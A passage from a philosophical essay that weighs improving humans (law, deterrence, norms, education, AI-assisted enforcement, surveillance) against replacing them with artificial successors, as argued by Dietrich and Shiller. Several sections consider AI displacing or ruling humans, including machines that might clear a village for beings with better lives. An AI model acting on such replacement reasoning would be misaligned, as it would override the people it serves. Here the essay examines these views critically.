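Some evidence supports this hope. In a 2016 study by Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz, 2,568 young people in 23 countries rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. They claimed more money in countries where corruption, tax evasion and political fraud had been common in 2003, when most of them were too young to have caused it. But state enforcement may also weaken honesty. Sara Lowes and colleagues (2017) studied descendants of people from the Kuba Kingdom, a Central African state that had courts and police centuries ago, and found that they cheated more in experiments than descendants of people who had lived just outside it. Parents may have made less effort to teach honesty when the state enforced it.

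Law may also change attitudes more easily when people have some part in making it. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues found in 2019 that in US states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, prejudice against gay people fell about twice as fast afterwards as before. In states where the Supreme Court imposed it, prejudice rose afterwards. Attitudes may already have been changing in the states that chose to legalise, so the faster fall can't all be attributed to the law.

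Compliance counts as moral improvement on the total-harm measure from the invented town even if it never becomes a habit, but on the measure of average character it counts only if it becomes a habit and then a motive.

### Certainty and severity

Suppose the manager can save 300 by dumping a drum of solvent in the river, and the fine is 1,000. If she has a 20% chance of getting caught, her expected fine is 200, so she dumps it. If extra inspections raise the chance to 40%, her expected fine is 400, so she pays for proper disposal.

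A fine of 2,000 would also raise her expected cost to 400, without any extra inspectors. In theory, a government could save money by catching few people and punishing them severely. But in *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

One explanation is that much of the cost of getting caught doesn't depend on the sentence. An arrest can cost someone her job and the respect of her family even if the court is lenient. Suppose this informal cost is worth 400 to the manager:

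| | Chance of getting caught | Fine | Expected cost, fine only | Expected cost, fine and lost standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 280 |
| Fine doubled | 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 480 |
| Inspections doubled | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 560 |

She still offends, because her expected cost of 280 is less than her gain of 300. Either change would stop her, but doubling the inspections now adds 280 to her expected cost, while doubling the fine adds only 200.

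Adding years to a long sentence also seems to deter fewer crimes than the first few months do. Of five studies of imprisonment that Nagin finds convincing, two looked at young Americans reaching the age at which adult courts can try them. In one, the young people thought their chance of going to jail for car theft had risen by about 5 percentage points, but neither study found convincing evidence that they offended less. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who didn't, but the extra imprisonment probably cost more than the crimes it prevented.

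The largest effect was in a randomised trial where people who owed court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent and nearly certain jail term, even a short one. A penalty doesn't have to be severe to work, as long as it is unpleasant enough to matter.

Prison doesn't seem to improve the people who go there, either. Nagin and his co-authors found that, compared with punishments such as probation, it leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly increases it. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, prisons may teach people to commit crimes. Long sentences keep offenders off the streets, but many would have stopped offending anyway as they got older. Nagin cites a US study in which prisoners released at 40 or older were 56% less likely than those released at 24 or younger to be arrested for a violent crime within three years.

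He thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by standing where a thief would otherwise have stolen something. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply. When terrorism alerts led to perhaps 50% more police around the Mall in Washington, crime there fell. Neither change in policing was a response to local crime rates, so it is more likely that the police caused the difference.

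### Patrols at hot spots

Sentinels are most useful where crime is most common, and crime is concentrated in a few places. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and junctions produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd chose 110 of these hot spots and doubled the patrols at 55 of them for a year. According to *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"*, total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%, and observers saw disorder half as often at the places with extra patrols as at the others.

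Many police forces have since tested the idea. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) collected 78 tests, of which 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Crime also tended to fall in neighbouring streets, so offenders didn't usually just move there. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised trials.

How small the effect of hot spots policing appears depends partly on how it is calculated. In *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, Braga and Weisburd (2020) found that the usual measure of effect size implied a fall in crime of about 8%. That measure suits test scores better than crime counts, because the result changes with the area and period over which researchers average the counts. When Braga and Weisburd compared the percentage change at patrolled places with the change elsewhere,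 the fall was 16%. They give good reasons for preferring the second figure, but both figures describe crime at the hot spots, not across a whole city.

*Place Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest trial, which had more sobering results for a whole city. Bogotá worked with the researchers and randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled patrols, better city services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but much of it, especially property crime, seemed to move nearby. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than 2% to 3% in total crime across the city, though they saw signs of a 5% fall in murders and rapes. In the version published in 2021, they suggest that thieves with a lasting motive will move to another street, while a fight prevented one night may never happen.

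Recent results also vary. An English trial described by Thames Valley's police and crime commissioner increased patrols but produced no statistically significant fall in crime. The Institute for Security Studies' *What works for hotspot patrols in Cape Town* (2025) reports that targeted patrols there significantly reduced violent crime without extra resources. Police can reduce crime by putting officers in the right places, but patrols alone are unlikely to halve it.

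### Inspectors who tell the truth

A police officer outside the chemical plant wouldn't know that the reading was false. In occupied Denmark, fraud rose much less than robbery when the police disappeared, presumably because visible police had never done much to prevent it. Regulators need accurate information to deter calculated offences committed in an office.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a system at some of the plants that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and independently repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. China had a similar problem with officials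 who reported air pollution in their own cities. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that when the government automated the monitors, reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35%, even though the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

Both reforms improved the readings without making anyone more moral, and they cost far less than stationing an officer at every pipe. But better readings are only useful if someone acts on them, and a regulator who wants to protect local jobs can ignore them.

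### Norms and expectations

Most people obey most laws even when no inspector is likely to come. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), Tyler agrees that the risk of punishment affects behaviour but argues that deterrence is a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance, and that other approaches can achieve as much or more for less money. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he used a survey of 1,575 people in Chicago and found that they obeyed the law more because they thought the authorities were legitimate than because they feared punishment.

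People also obey because of what they expect from one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that a person follows because she believes enough other people follow it and enough of them think she should. Suppose every plant manager in the region would report leaks if most of the others did, but each believes the others lie. They will all lie, though none is happy about it. If a trade association published proof that most plants had started to report honestly, the rest might follow without any change in their values.

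Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found something like this in an experiment in Saudi Arabia, published in 2020. Most of the young married men they surveyed thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. Months later, the wives of these men were also more likely to have had a job interview.

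Expectations can also make conduct worse. In experiments that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao reported in 2009, people decided how much money to share with a stranger. Those who learned that others believed in sharing but usually didn't share tended not to share either. A campaign that complains about how many companies falsify their readings may therefore reassure the companies that do.

The effects of norms are usually hard to separate from those of enforcement, because a country with honest citizens often has good police as well. Ray Fisman and Edward Miguel separated them by studying diplomats in New York, who came from nearly every country, faced the same parking rules and, until late 2002, had immunity from the fines. In about five years, the diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. Kuwait's diplomats collected nearly 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Norway and Sweden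 had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally broke the rules more often. Since the Norwegians weren't forced to park legally, they must have been following norms they brought from home.

Then New York gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates of persistent offenders, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. Enforcement quickly changed the behaviour of diplomats from countries whose norms had not been enough. Diplomats with strong norms had already behaved well without it, at no cost to the city.

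Enforcement can also weaken a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $3 at the time) for parents more than ten minutes late, and lateness roughly doubled. One likely reason is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now thought they were paying for her time. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, which suggests that the guilt didn't return.

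A fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have brought the parents back on time, but small charges sometimes work well too. In England, supermarkets handed out over 90% fewer plastic bags after the government made them charge 5p for each. Shoppers learned from the charge that using a bag was wasteful, whereas the day-care parents seem to have concluded from their fine that lateness was fairly cheap. If the regulator fined the chemical plant less than the cost of a repair, the owners might likewise start treating the fine as the price of a leak.

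### Have upbringing and education failed?

Dietrich thinks that education and upbringing obviously don't work. In his 2007 article, he tells anyone who still believes in education to try it, since they have nothing to lose. Europeans have been trying it for several centuries, and historians can measure one of the results.

Manuel Eisner, a criminologist, collected hundreds of estimates of homicide rates from coroners' rolls, court records and modern statistics. In late medieval western Europe, the rate was roughly 20 to 50 per 100,000 people a year. It fell to about 3 by the eighteenth century and about 1 by the middle of the twentieth. The early figures are rough because records are missing and the populations of medieval towns are uncertain, but errors in the records are unlikely to explain a difference of 20 times or more. Modern surgeons also save people who would once have died of their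 wounds, but most of the fall came before surgeons could do much for stab wounds.

Eisner connects the decline to stronger states and to the spread of self-control, which schools, churches and employers all encouraged. It is very hard to say how much each contributed. Professional police forces mainly appeared in the nineteenth century, after most of the decline, so a higher chance of arrest by a patrolling officer can't be the main cause.

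Peter Frost and Henry Harpending proposed an evolutionary explanation for the decline in violence in 2015, suggesting that European courts had executed so many violent men that the population became genetically more peaceful. Even if this had some effect, it can't explain changes within a single generation, such as the fall of more than 40% in the US homicide rate between 1991 and 2000. Homicide rates had also risen in much of the West from the 1960s, so the decline isn't guaranteed to continue.

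Trials test the claim about education more directly. In Chicago, Sara Heller and colleagues (2017) studied a programme that taught teenage boys to slow down and question their first reaction in a conflict. It cut arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50% while it lasted, though the fall did not clearly continue afterwards. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and colleagues offered 999 men, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing, eight weeks of group therapy, $200, both or neither. Ten years later, men who had received both were about half as likely as those who had received neither to report robbing people, selling drugs or fighting in the street, though the men may have hidden some crimes from the interviewers.

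Dietrich could answer that he was talking about the capacity for evil. A man who has learned to control his temper can still lose it, and peaceful countries have slid into civil war. That is true, but the capacity matters because of the harm people do with it. If a society reduces murders by 95%, that is a real improvement, even if its members are still capable of murder.

*De la biomejora moral a la IA para la mejora moral* (Neira Castro, 2024) reports a better objection, which Persson and Savulescu also make. A person can't easily pass on the moral progress of a lifetime, so each generation has to start again. But laws and norms outlive the people who made them. For example, young Londoners don't need persuading not to duel, because they grow up in a city where no one does. Dietrich partly accepts this, since he says societies improve through society's influence on individuals as well as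 through individual moral growth. Neira Castro himself argues that plans for moral enhancement must account for norms and incentives.

The decline of violence addresses only some of Dietrich's concerns. People became less violent toward one another over the same centuries in which they cleared forests and overfished the seas, and they now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly legally. Enforcement can't reduce a harm that the law permits, so someone would first have to persuade people to change the law.

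### What AI adds to enforcement

AI can raise the chance of catching offenders without a matching rise in officers. In New South Wales, Australia, roadside cameras photograph drivers, software picks out those who seem to be holding a phone, and a person checks the picture before anyone is fined. In a 2019 trial, the cameras caught about 1 driver in 80. A few years after fines began, the figure was roughly 1 in 1,000. Some drivers may just be holding their phones lower, but such a large drop suggests that many have stopped. Research on deterrence would predict this, since the cameras made getting caught far more likely.

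Police also use AI to match faces. London's Metropolitan Police puts cameras in busy streets and compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than 3 million faces and made 962 arrests after matches. The force counted only ten false alerts, but eight of them involved black people. The system finds wanted people, but these figures don't show whether crime fell, because wanted people are only some of those who commit crimes and others may avoid the cameras.

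Software that predicts crime has a weaker record. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols in Los Angeles guided by an algorithm reduced crime by about 7%, while those guided by human analysts had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded a company to sell the software. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020. Journalists at The Markup checked more than 23,000 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime.

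Such software can also reproduce the habits of the police who supply its data. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran a similar algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods, although surveys suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city. The extra officers would then have made more arrests there, which would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

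The European Union's AI Act restricts several of these practices, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on a profile or on personality traits. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may not scan faces in public in real time except for a few purposes:

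- to search for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

Even then, national law must permit the scan and a judge or independent authority must approve it, although in an emergency the police can start scanning and apply for approval within 24 hours. The bans don't cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries, or a meter on a chemical tank. London's street cameras fall outside the Act because Britain has left the EU.

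### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a situation in which much more surveillance might be worth having. He compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. Most have been good or mixed, but a future invention might let almost anyone destroy a city, as if people could make nuclear weapons in a kitchen. Among billions of people, a few would do so. Bostrom argues that civilisation could survive such an invention only if governments could stop nearly everyone who tried to use it this way.

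Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, AI screens the recordings, and a human officer steps in when someone seems to be building a weapon. Bostrom knows how sinister this sounds and doesn't propose introducing it now. He wants people to consider whether they could develop the ability to monitor people this way before they needed it.

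The policing would have to be almost perfect. In the earlier example of 100 people who would destroy the world if they could, cutting the danger by 95% still left a 22% risk over 50 years. Police who stopped 99.9% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would reduce that risk to about 0.5%. No patrol experiment has come close to that success rate.

False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 who are planning an attack. The system detects 99 of them and wrongly flags only 1 innocent person in 1,000. It would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. Officers would have to investigate every alarm quickly, and they might become careless after the first few hundred false ones.

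A government could avoid much of this by controlling dangerous materials instead of watching everyone. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a deadly virus, and these checks affect very few people. Bostrom also discusses narrower measures like this. Mass surveillance would be the last resort, for when people could make a dangerous invention from ordinary ingredients.

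### Objections to near-perfect enforcement

Perfect enforcement would also apply to bad laws. In 2013 the security engineer Moxie Marlinspike argued that a society learns which laws are wrong partly by seeing people break them without doing harm. He pointed out that gay sex had been illegal in parts of the United States until recently. If the police had caught every offender, voters might never have come to support same-sex marriage, because few of them would have known a gay couple.

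Ulysses S. Grant argued the opposite in his 1869 inaugural address as US president, saying that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. If cameras fined every driver who slightly exceeded a foolish speed limit, voters would soon demand a better one. Patchy enforcement can keep such a law in place, because most people never suffer from it and the police can use it against those they dislike. But Grant's method depends on the victims having enough votes or friends to change the law. Gay people in the 1950s had neither, so strict enforcement would have brought more prison sentences rather than repeal.

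Some people also break a law to change it. Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in 1955, and Martin Luther King later argued that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. A system that always caught offenders would still allow such protests, since Parks expected the driver to see her, but a system that physically prevented the offence would not. Some justified lawbreaking has to remain secret. The people who hid escaped slaves on their way to Canada could not have helped anyone if the authorities had watched every house.

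Defenders of strong enforcement can reply that it should cover only acts that hardly anyone would defend, such as murder and mass poisoning, because no great moral reform has depended on the freedom to commit such acts. This is a good answer as long as the list stays short. But once a government has paid for cameras that can detect murderers, using them to look for protesters costs little more, and some other crime will always seem serious enough to add to the list.

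Governments have already used such systems against their opponents. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang, in western China, fed personal data into a system that flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology helped them prevent later protests.

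AI would also make rulers less dependent on other people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees, besides its many informers, to watch a population of 16 million. A government that relies on that many people has to worry that some will refuse orders, leak documents or sympathise with protesters. Software that watches everyone follows orders unless somebody designs it to refuse.

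Legal safeguards can reduce this danger. Courts can require a warrant for each search, companies can delete recordings after a few days, and independent auditors can check what officials searched for. Surveillance can also be used to monitor people in power, as when a city makes police officers wear cameras. These measures work best with independent judges and elections that governments can lose, but a government that wants to abuse the system will try to weaken both. A meter on the manager's tank carries much less risk because it records only solvent levels, which can't be used to find out how she votes.

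## Does improving people remove the reason to replace them?

Whether improving people is enough depends on why someone wants to replace them. A meter on the tank would help keep solvent out of the river, but the manager would still want to lie, and she would still grow old and need land to grow her food. Dietrich objects mainly to the harm people do, so anything that reduces the harm weakens his case. He could insist that the harm must stop completely, but successors who made choices might not meet that standard either. Shiller objects that human lives are worse than artificial lives could be. Making the manager honest wouldn't answer that objection, because she would still get diseases such as arthritis.

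### Repairing humans or starting afresh

Shiller considers the objection that humans can become nearly perfect themselves. Medicine has improved enormously over the past century, and in another century doctors might cure most diseases, postpone death indefinitely and correct psychological faults by changing genes.

He replies that it will probably be easier to build new lives without human faults than to remove the faults from humans. Human bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair. A person's character depends on complicated interactions between genes and surroundings, so removing one fault may cause a bigger problem elsewhere. He also thinks researchers are progressing much faster toward AI than toward a cure for human vices.

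The evidence on drugs and brain stimulation partly supports Shiller, since several treatments improved one kind of behaviour and worsened another. But AI engineers have a similar problem. They train a system on huge amounts of data instead of choosing its traits directly, then find out how it behaves, and training away one fault can introduce another. Shiller's reply partly depends on his initial assumption that leaving vices out of machines would be comparatively easy, which is what he has to prove.

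Fast progress in AI could also speed up the repair of humans. If people can build minds that surpass their own in every respect, they can ask those minds to work on medicine. Some improvements don't require repair. For example, homicide in western Europe fell to a small fraction of its medieval rate without anyone learning how to remove the capacity for murder. Shiller's argument is stronger for ageing, which no law can prevent.

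Shiller's other reply is that humans would still use more resources than artificial beings, even if doctors could perfect humans as quickly as engineers could perfect machines. Nobody knows whether that is true. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but the average person uses roughly 25 times that once heating, transport and industry are included. A single AI chip can use several hundred watts, and nobody can yet say how many chips a being with a good life would need. Hardware will probably become more efficient, so he may turn out to be right.

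Even then, the saving matters only if a larger number of good lives makes the world better. Shiller leaves this open. He says our reasons to care about the future may favor having as many people as possible live very well, or making whoever exists as well off as possible. If only the quality of lives matters, a small population of healthy, honest humans would be as good as a vast population of equally happy machines.

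Merging with AI would avoid both replies only if it were nearly complete. An implant has to work with a brain that didn't evolve for implants, and a person with one still needs as much food as before, plus electricity. If surgeons replaced the manager's brain and body, engineers could repair her like any other machine, and she would need no farmland. But she would differ from a successor mainly in having once been human, and Shiller could still ask why the electricity should go to her rather than to a newly built being with a happier life.

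### The odds that replacement would need

The answer depends heavily on the numbers, as an invented comparison shows. Suppose the human world is now worth 100 points. Improving people has a 60% chance of raising this to 130 and a 40% chance of backfiring slightly and lowering it to 95. The expected value of improvement is 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 95 = 116.

Replacement is worth 200 if the successors are conscious and good, and 0 otherwise. If the chance of success is *p*, replacement has an expected value of 200*p*, which is more than 116 only if *p* is above 58%.

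If the same resources support ten times as many successors, and well-being adds up across individuals, success is worth 2,000. Replacement then has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above 5.8%. Someone who accepts this reasoning should replace humanity even if she thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody will be left to feel anything.

Failure could also be worse than an empty world, because the successors might be conscious and miserable. The table includes this possibility:

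| | If replacement succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success needed to beat 116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of successors, failure leaves nobody conscious | 200 | 0 | 58% |
| Ten times as many, failure leaves nobody conscious | 2,000 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Same number, failure means misery | 200 | −200 | 79% |
| Ten times as many, failure means misery | 2,000 | −2,000 | 53% |

A larger population makes replacement look like an excellent bet only if failure is harmless, because if failure means misery, the larger population also multiplies the suffering.

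The 5.8% threshold also depends on judging outcomes by total well-being. If we judge them by average well-being instead, ten times as many equally happy successors are no better than the original number, and the threshold goes back to 58%.

Bentham's Bulldog describes another rival to the total view, the critical-level theory, on which an extra happy life improves the world only if it is happier than a set level. The two theories can disagree drastically about which future is best. Suppose the 2,000 points came from 10,000 successors with lives worth 0.2 points each, and the critical level was 0.5. Each successor would then count as a loss of 0.3, for a total loss of 3,000. But this theory wouldn't rule out replacing humans with Shiller's successors, whose lives are supposed to be much better than human ones.

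On a person-affecting view, there is no moral reason to create extra happy beings. The 2,000 points would then not count, and only the effects on people who exist anyway would matter. Bentham's Bulldog notes that many versions of this view favour extra happy people if they are psychologically continuous with existing ones. On those versions, the benefits of merger would count, but not the benefits of creating separate beings.

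Even someone who accepts the total view has little reason to remove the last humans, since adding successors produces nearly all of the gain.

### Improving people first

If people improve themselves now, they can still decide to build successors later, but they can't reverse a decision to be replaced once they have died out. This makes waiting more valuable than the comparison suggests.

Suppose people spend a century improving themselves and studying artificial minds, and then learn for certain whether artificial successors would be conscious and good. If so, the successors replace humanity, and the delay reduces the result from 200 points to 190. If not, people keep the 116 points from improvement. If the chance that successors would be conscious and good is 58%, replacing humanity at once is worth 0.58 × 200, or 116 points, and waiting is worth 0.58 × 190 + 0.42 × 116, or about 159. Replacing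 humanity at once is better only if that chance is above 92%.

Waiting is attractive even on the total view. If success is worth 2,000 points now and 1,900 in a century, immediate replacement needs a 54% chance of success, rather than 5.8%. The true loss from delay might be much smaller. Shiller thinks replacement could bring about a perpetual utopia, with benefits accumulating over every later generation. If that utopia lasted a billion years, starting it a century late would lose one ten-millionth of it.

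These calculations assume that a century of research would settle the question. If scientists never find a test for consciousness, people could wait forever without learning the answer, but that would be a poor reason to go ahead with replacing them.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that caution favours humans. Leaving power with people may also be hard to reverse, since humans have sometimes kept harmful institutions for very long periods. According to the essay, it isn't obvious that human control with the option of passing power to AI is safer than AI control with the option of passing it back. This is a reasonable point about handoff, although people who wanted power back would need the AI's cooperation. It doesn't apply to replacement, because nobody would be left to take the power back.

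Some ways of improving people are also hard to undo. Legislators can repeal a law and a person can stop consulting a chatbot, but parents can't take back a genetic change their grandchildren have inherited. A treatment that made people unable to want its removal would be the hardest to reverse. The advantage of waiting therefore applies mainly to advice, education, norms, laws, and drugs that people can stop taking.

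### What living people would lose

The comparison also treats people as mere places where well-being occurs, so it leaves out whether anyone agreed to the change and whose plans it ruined.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers a situation from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler thinks many of the things people do would start to seem pointless. A researcher might give up on a cure for cancer that would take longer to find than anyone had left to live. Artificial successors would solve only part of this problem, because they could read human novels and build on human mathematics but would have no use for a cure for cancer.

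Shiller has to count this loss, because his principle requires only small sacrifices. He could answer that a culture that looked forward to its artificial descendants would feel the loss less. That may be true, but people would have to come to feel that way themselves. If a government spent decades persuading them that their grandchildren wouldn't be worth the farmland needed to feed them, their agreement would be weak evidence that the loss was small.

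It is also easier to get consent for improving people than for replacing them. If the manager asks a doctor to treat her temper, her neighbour doesn't have to do the same. But if 99% of people agreed to replacement, about 80 million would not, and a majority vote wouldn't entitle anyone to stop them from having families.

### The human prejudice

Some people would refuse to give way even if the successors were better and everyone else had agreed. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended this kind of loyalty in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He denied that humans are important from any cosmic point of view, but he saw nothing suspicious in their being important to one another. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, report his example of a burning building. If we hear that human beings are trapped inside, we send help without asking what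 they are like. Williams thought that "they are human" was a reason that needed no further support.

Williams also wrote about hostile aliens. According to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), he thought the only question left in that case was "Which side are you on?" The question is harder to apply to successors, because people would have built them, and someone who loved one as a daughter might not think there were two sides.

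Savulescu answers Williams by supposing that the humans in the burning building are permanently unconscious. We would then feel much less need to send every fire engine in the city, so Savulescu concludes that the victims in the original case mattered because they were persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness, and not because they were human. Pugh and colleagues imagine a kindly alien with all the capacities of a person. They think that if we can save either the alien or a permanently unconscious human, we must save the alien.

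But when Pugh and colleagues put a conscious human in one room and the alien in the other, they accept that we might be allowed to choose the human. Many people would let a man save his drowning brother instead of two strangers, but wouldn't let him favour one stranger over two others on the basis of shared race. So an attachment can justify favouritism only if it is valuable. Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans might have such an attachment to one another because they developed their most valuable capacities together, over a history they share only with each other. They think this gives us only a weak reason to favour humans, which applies after we have met our duties to all persons, and they admit that the preference may turn out to be prejudice.

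Williams still has defenders. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends him against Savulescu's complaints that he underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also takes his side.

Savulescu seems right about the fire, but even a weak reason to favour humanity may be enough to resist replacement. The alien is already in the building and will die if nobody comes. Successors who don't exist don't need rescuing, and we wouldn't break any duty to them by never building them. So the reason to favour humanity would have to compete only with the general reason to make the future better, not with a duty to rescue. That general reason could still be strong, especially on the total view.

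Loyalty to humanity can also be a reason not to improve it. Williams warned that hopes for self-improvement can come "dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". This describes Dietrich well, but not most people who want to be better. Pugh and colleagues reply that improving human nature isn't the same as replacing it wholesale. A father who takes a drug to stop shouting at his children may do it because he likes the rest of his life.

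### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He gave two main reasons. People may value a thing as the particular thing it is and not just for the amount of value in it, or they may value it because of its relation to them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate the first reason with the Great Pyramid, which we might refuse to demolish to make room for a finer one. They illustrate the second with a shaky dining table that a family might keep because a grandfather built it, even though any shop sells better ones.

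Cohen thought both reasons applied to humans. Humans are valuable creatures and, as he put it, "they are us". He wouldn't want to remove all of our bad features, such as envy, because some belong to the package we cherish.

Cohen's view fits replacement by force better than Shiller's gradual kind, in which people die as they would have anyway and strangers replace the great-grandchildren they would have had. A follower of Cohen therefore has to say that the valuable thing is humanity itself, with its languages, families and traditions, which can last much longer than any person. That seems plausible, since people mourn a dead language even if its last speaker died of old age.

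Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias. If the bias makes the improved human world count for 50% more, 174 points instead of 116, replacement by the same number of successors would need an 87% chance of success. With ten times as many successors, it would need only an 8.7% chance. Someone who wants to reject replacement on Cohen's grounds must therefore either have an enormous bias or deny that well-being simply adds up.

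The bias is much less of an obstacle to improving people. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu argued in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) that the bias provides no sweeping objection to enhancement and may support the kinds that preserve what is valuable in people. Treatments that slow ageing are an example, because ageing takes away abilities people cherish. Law and regulation fit Cohen's view even better, because they can stop a person from poisoning a river without removing anything from her character.

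### Becoming a person among others

For Savulescu, whether someone is a person depends on what their mind can do. In much African philosophy, personhood is also a moral achievement. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that someone becomes a person through a community, by taking on duties to others, and that they can fail to become one. In *The ethics at the intersection of artificial intelligence and transhumanism*, Chimakonam (2024) uses this tradition to criticise both merging with AI and rule by machines.

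She fears that people who radically enhanced themselves with AI would become "intelligent moral machines", without what Harris calls the freedom to fall. She compares them to someone who helps a lost dog but leaves an injured cat to die because she is afraid of cats. The enhanced could not choose to do wrong, just as that person could not really choose to save the cat. If personhood comes from deciding whether to meet one's obligations, the enhanced would have lost the means of achieving it.

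This objection, like Harris's, applies only to changes that make wrongdoing impossible. Chimakonam says that a world with hideous evils is far better than one without responsibility. Many readers won't go that far, and the victims of those evils might disagree.

Her other fear is that morally superior machines would treat humans as humans treat animals, looking after them but not consulting them. They might even clear away a village for their own purposes, as industrialists clear a forest. The comparison doesn't show what morally superior beings would do, because industrialists are not known to be morally superior. But even unselfish machines might clear the village if they reasoned, as Shiller does, that its land could support beings with better lives.

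Under Chimakonam's own test, an action is right if it contributes to the common good and also adds to the moral excellence of individuals, with exceptions for extreme necessity. The test makes it hard to justify replacement, since humans can't become more excellent by ceasing to exist. It also implies that installing Pavel's tamper-proof meter would be wrong unless the danger was extreme, because the meter serves the town but doesn't make him any better. That result is awkward, since most people in the town would want the meter anyway. The test works better as a reason to install the meter and also give Pavel some part in setting the rules or looking after the people downstream.

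She wants AI to complement humans. People and machines would normally work together for the common good, and each could pursue separate interests if this didn't harm the other. These principles are general, and she doesn't say how to settle a serious conflict between people and machines. But they offer a reason for coexistence that Shiller's calculation omits. If people become persons by living with others, machines might join that community without taking it over.

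### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want artificial successors only if humans are about to die out anyway. They think humans collectively have absolute value as conscious, rational beings. If there is no other such life in the universe, human extinction might be the end of nearly everything valuable. They therefore think people should try to survive, but if climate change or incurable viruses made that impossible, people should pass on what they could to artificial successors.

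Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to learn to imitate her sick daughter. Humanoid robots could likewise learn a living person's voice, memories, tastes and affections. The robots probably wouldn't be conscious, so they would preserve only part of what was valuable. But they might behave kindly, continue to study the world and perhaps recreate living things, eventually including beings like humans.

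This proposal avoids most of the objections to replacement. In the invented comparison, the alternative is now an empty world worth 0 instead of an improved one worth 116, so even a small chance of success is worth having. The robots wouldn't displace anyone, and someone could want them out of love for humanity.

It is less clear how much of value would survive in robots that felt nothing. A library is of little use if nobody will ever enjoy reading its books. The best reason to build such robots would be that they might bring conscious life back, but machines designed to look after frozen embryos might do that more directly than robots that copy people's manners.

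The emergency is also hard to define. The plan needs a slow disaster, because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build successors unless people had prepared them in advance. But a slow disaster would also leave time to save some humans. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that even a superintelligent AI might fail to reverse climate change or find a vaccine in time. That could be true, although severe warming would probably leave parts of the Earth habitable. A government that gave up on saving humans too early might build robots with money it should have spent on shelters.

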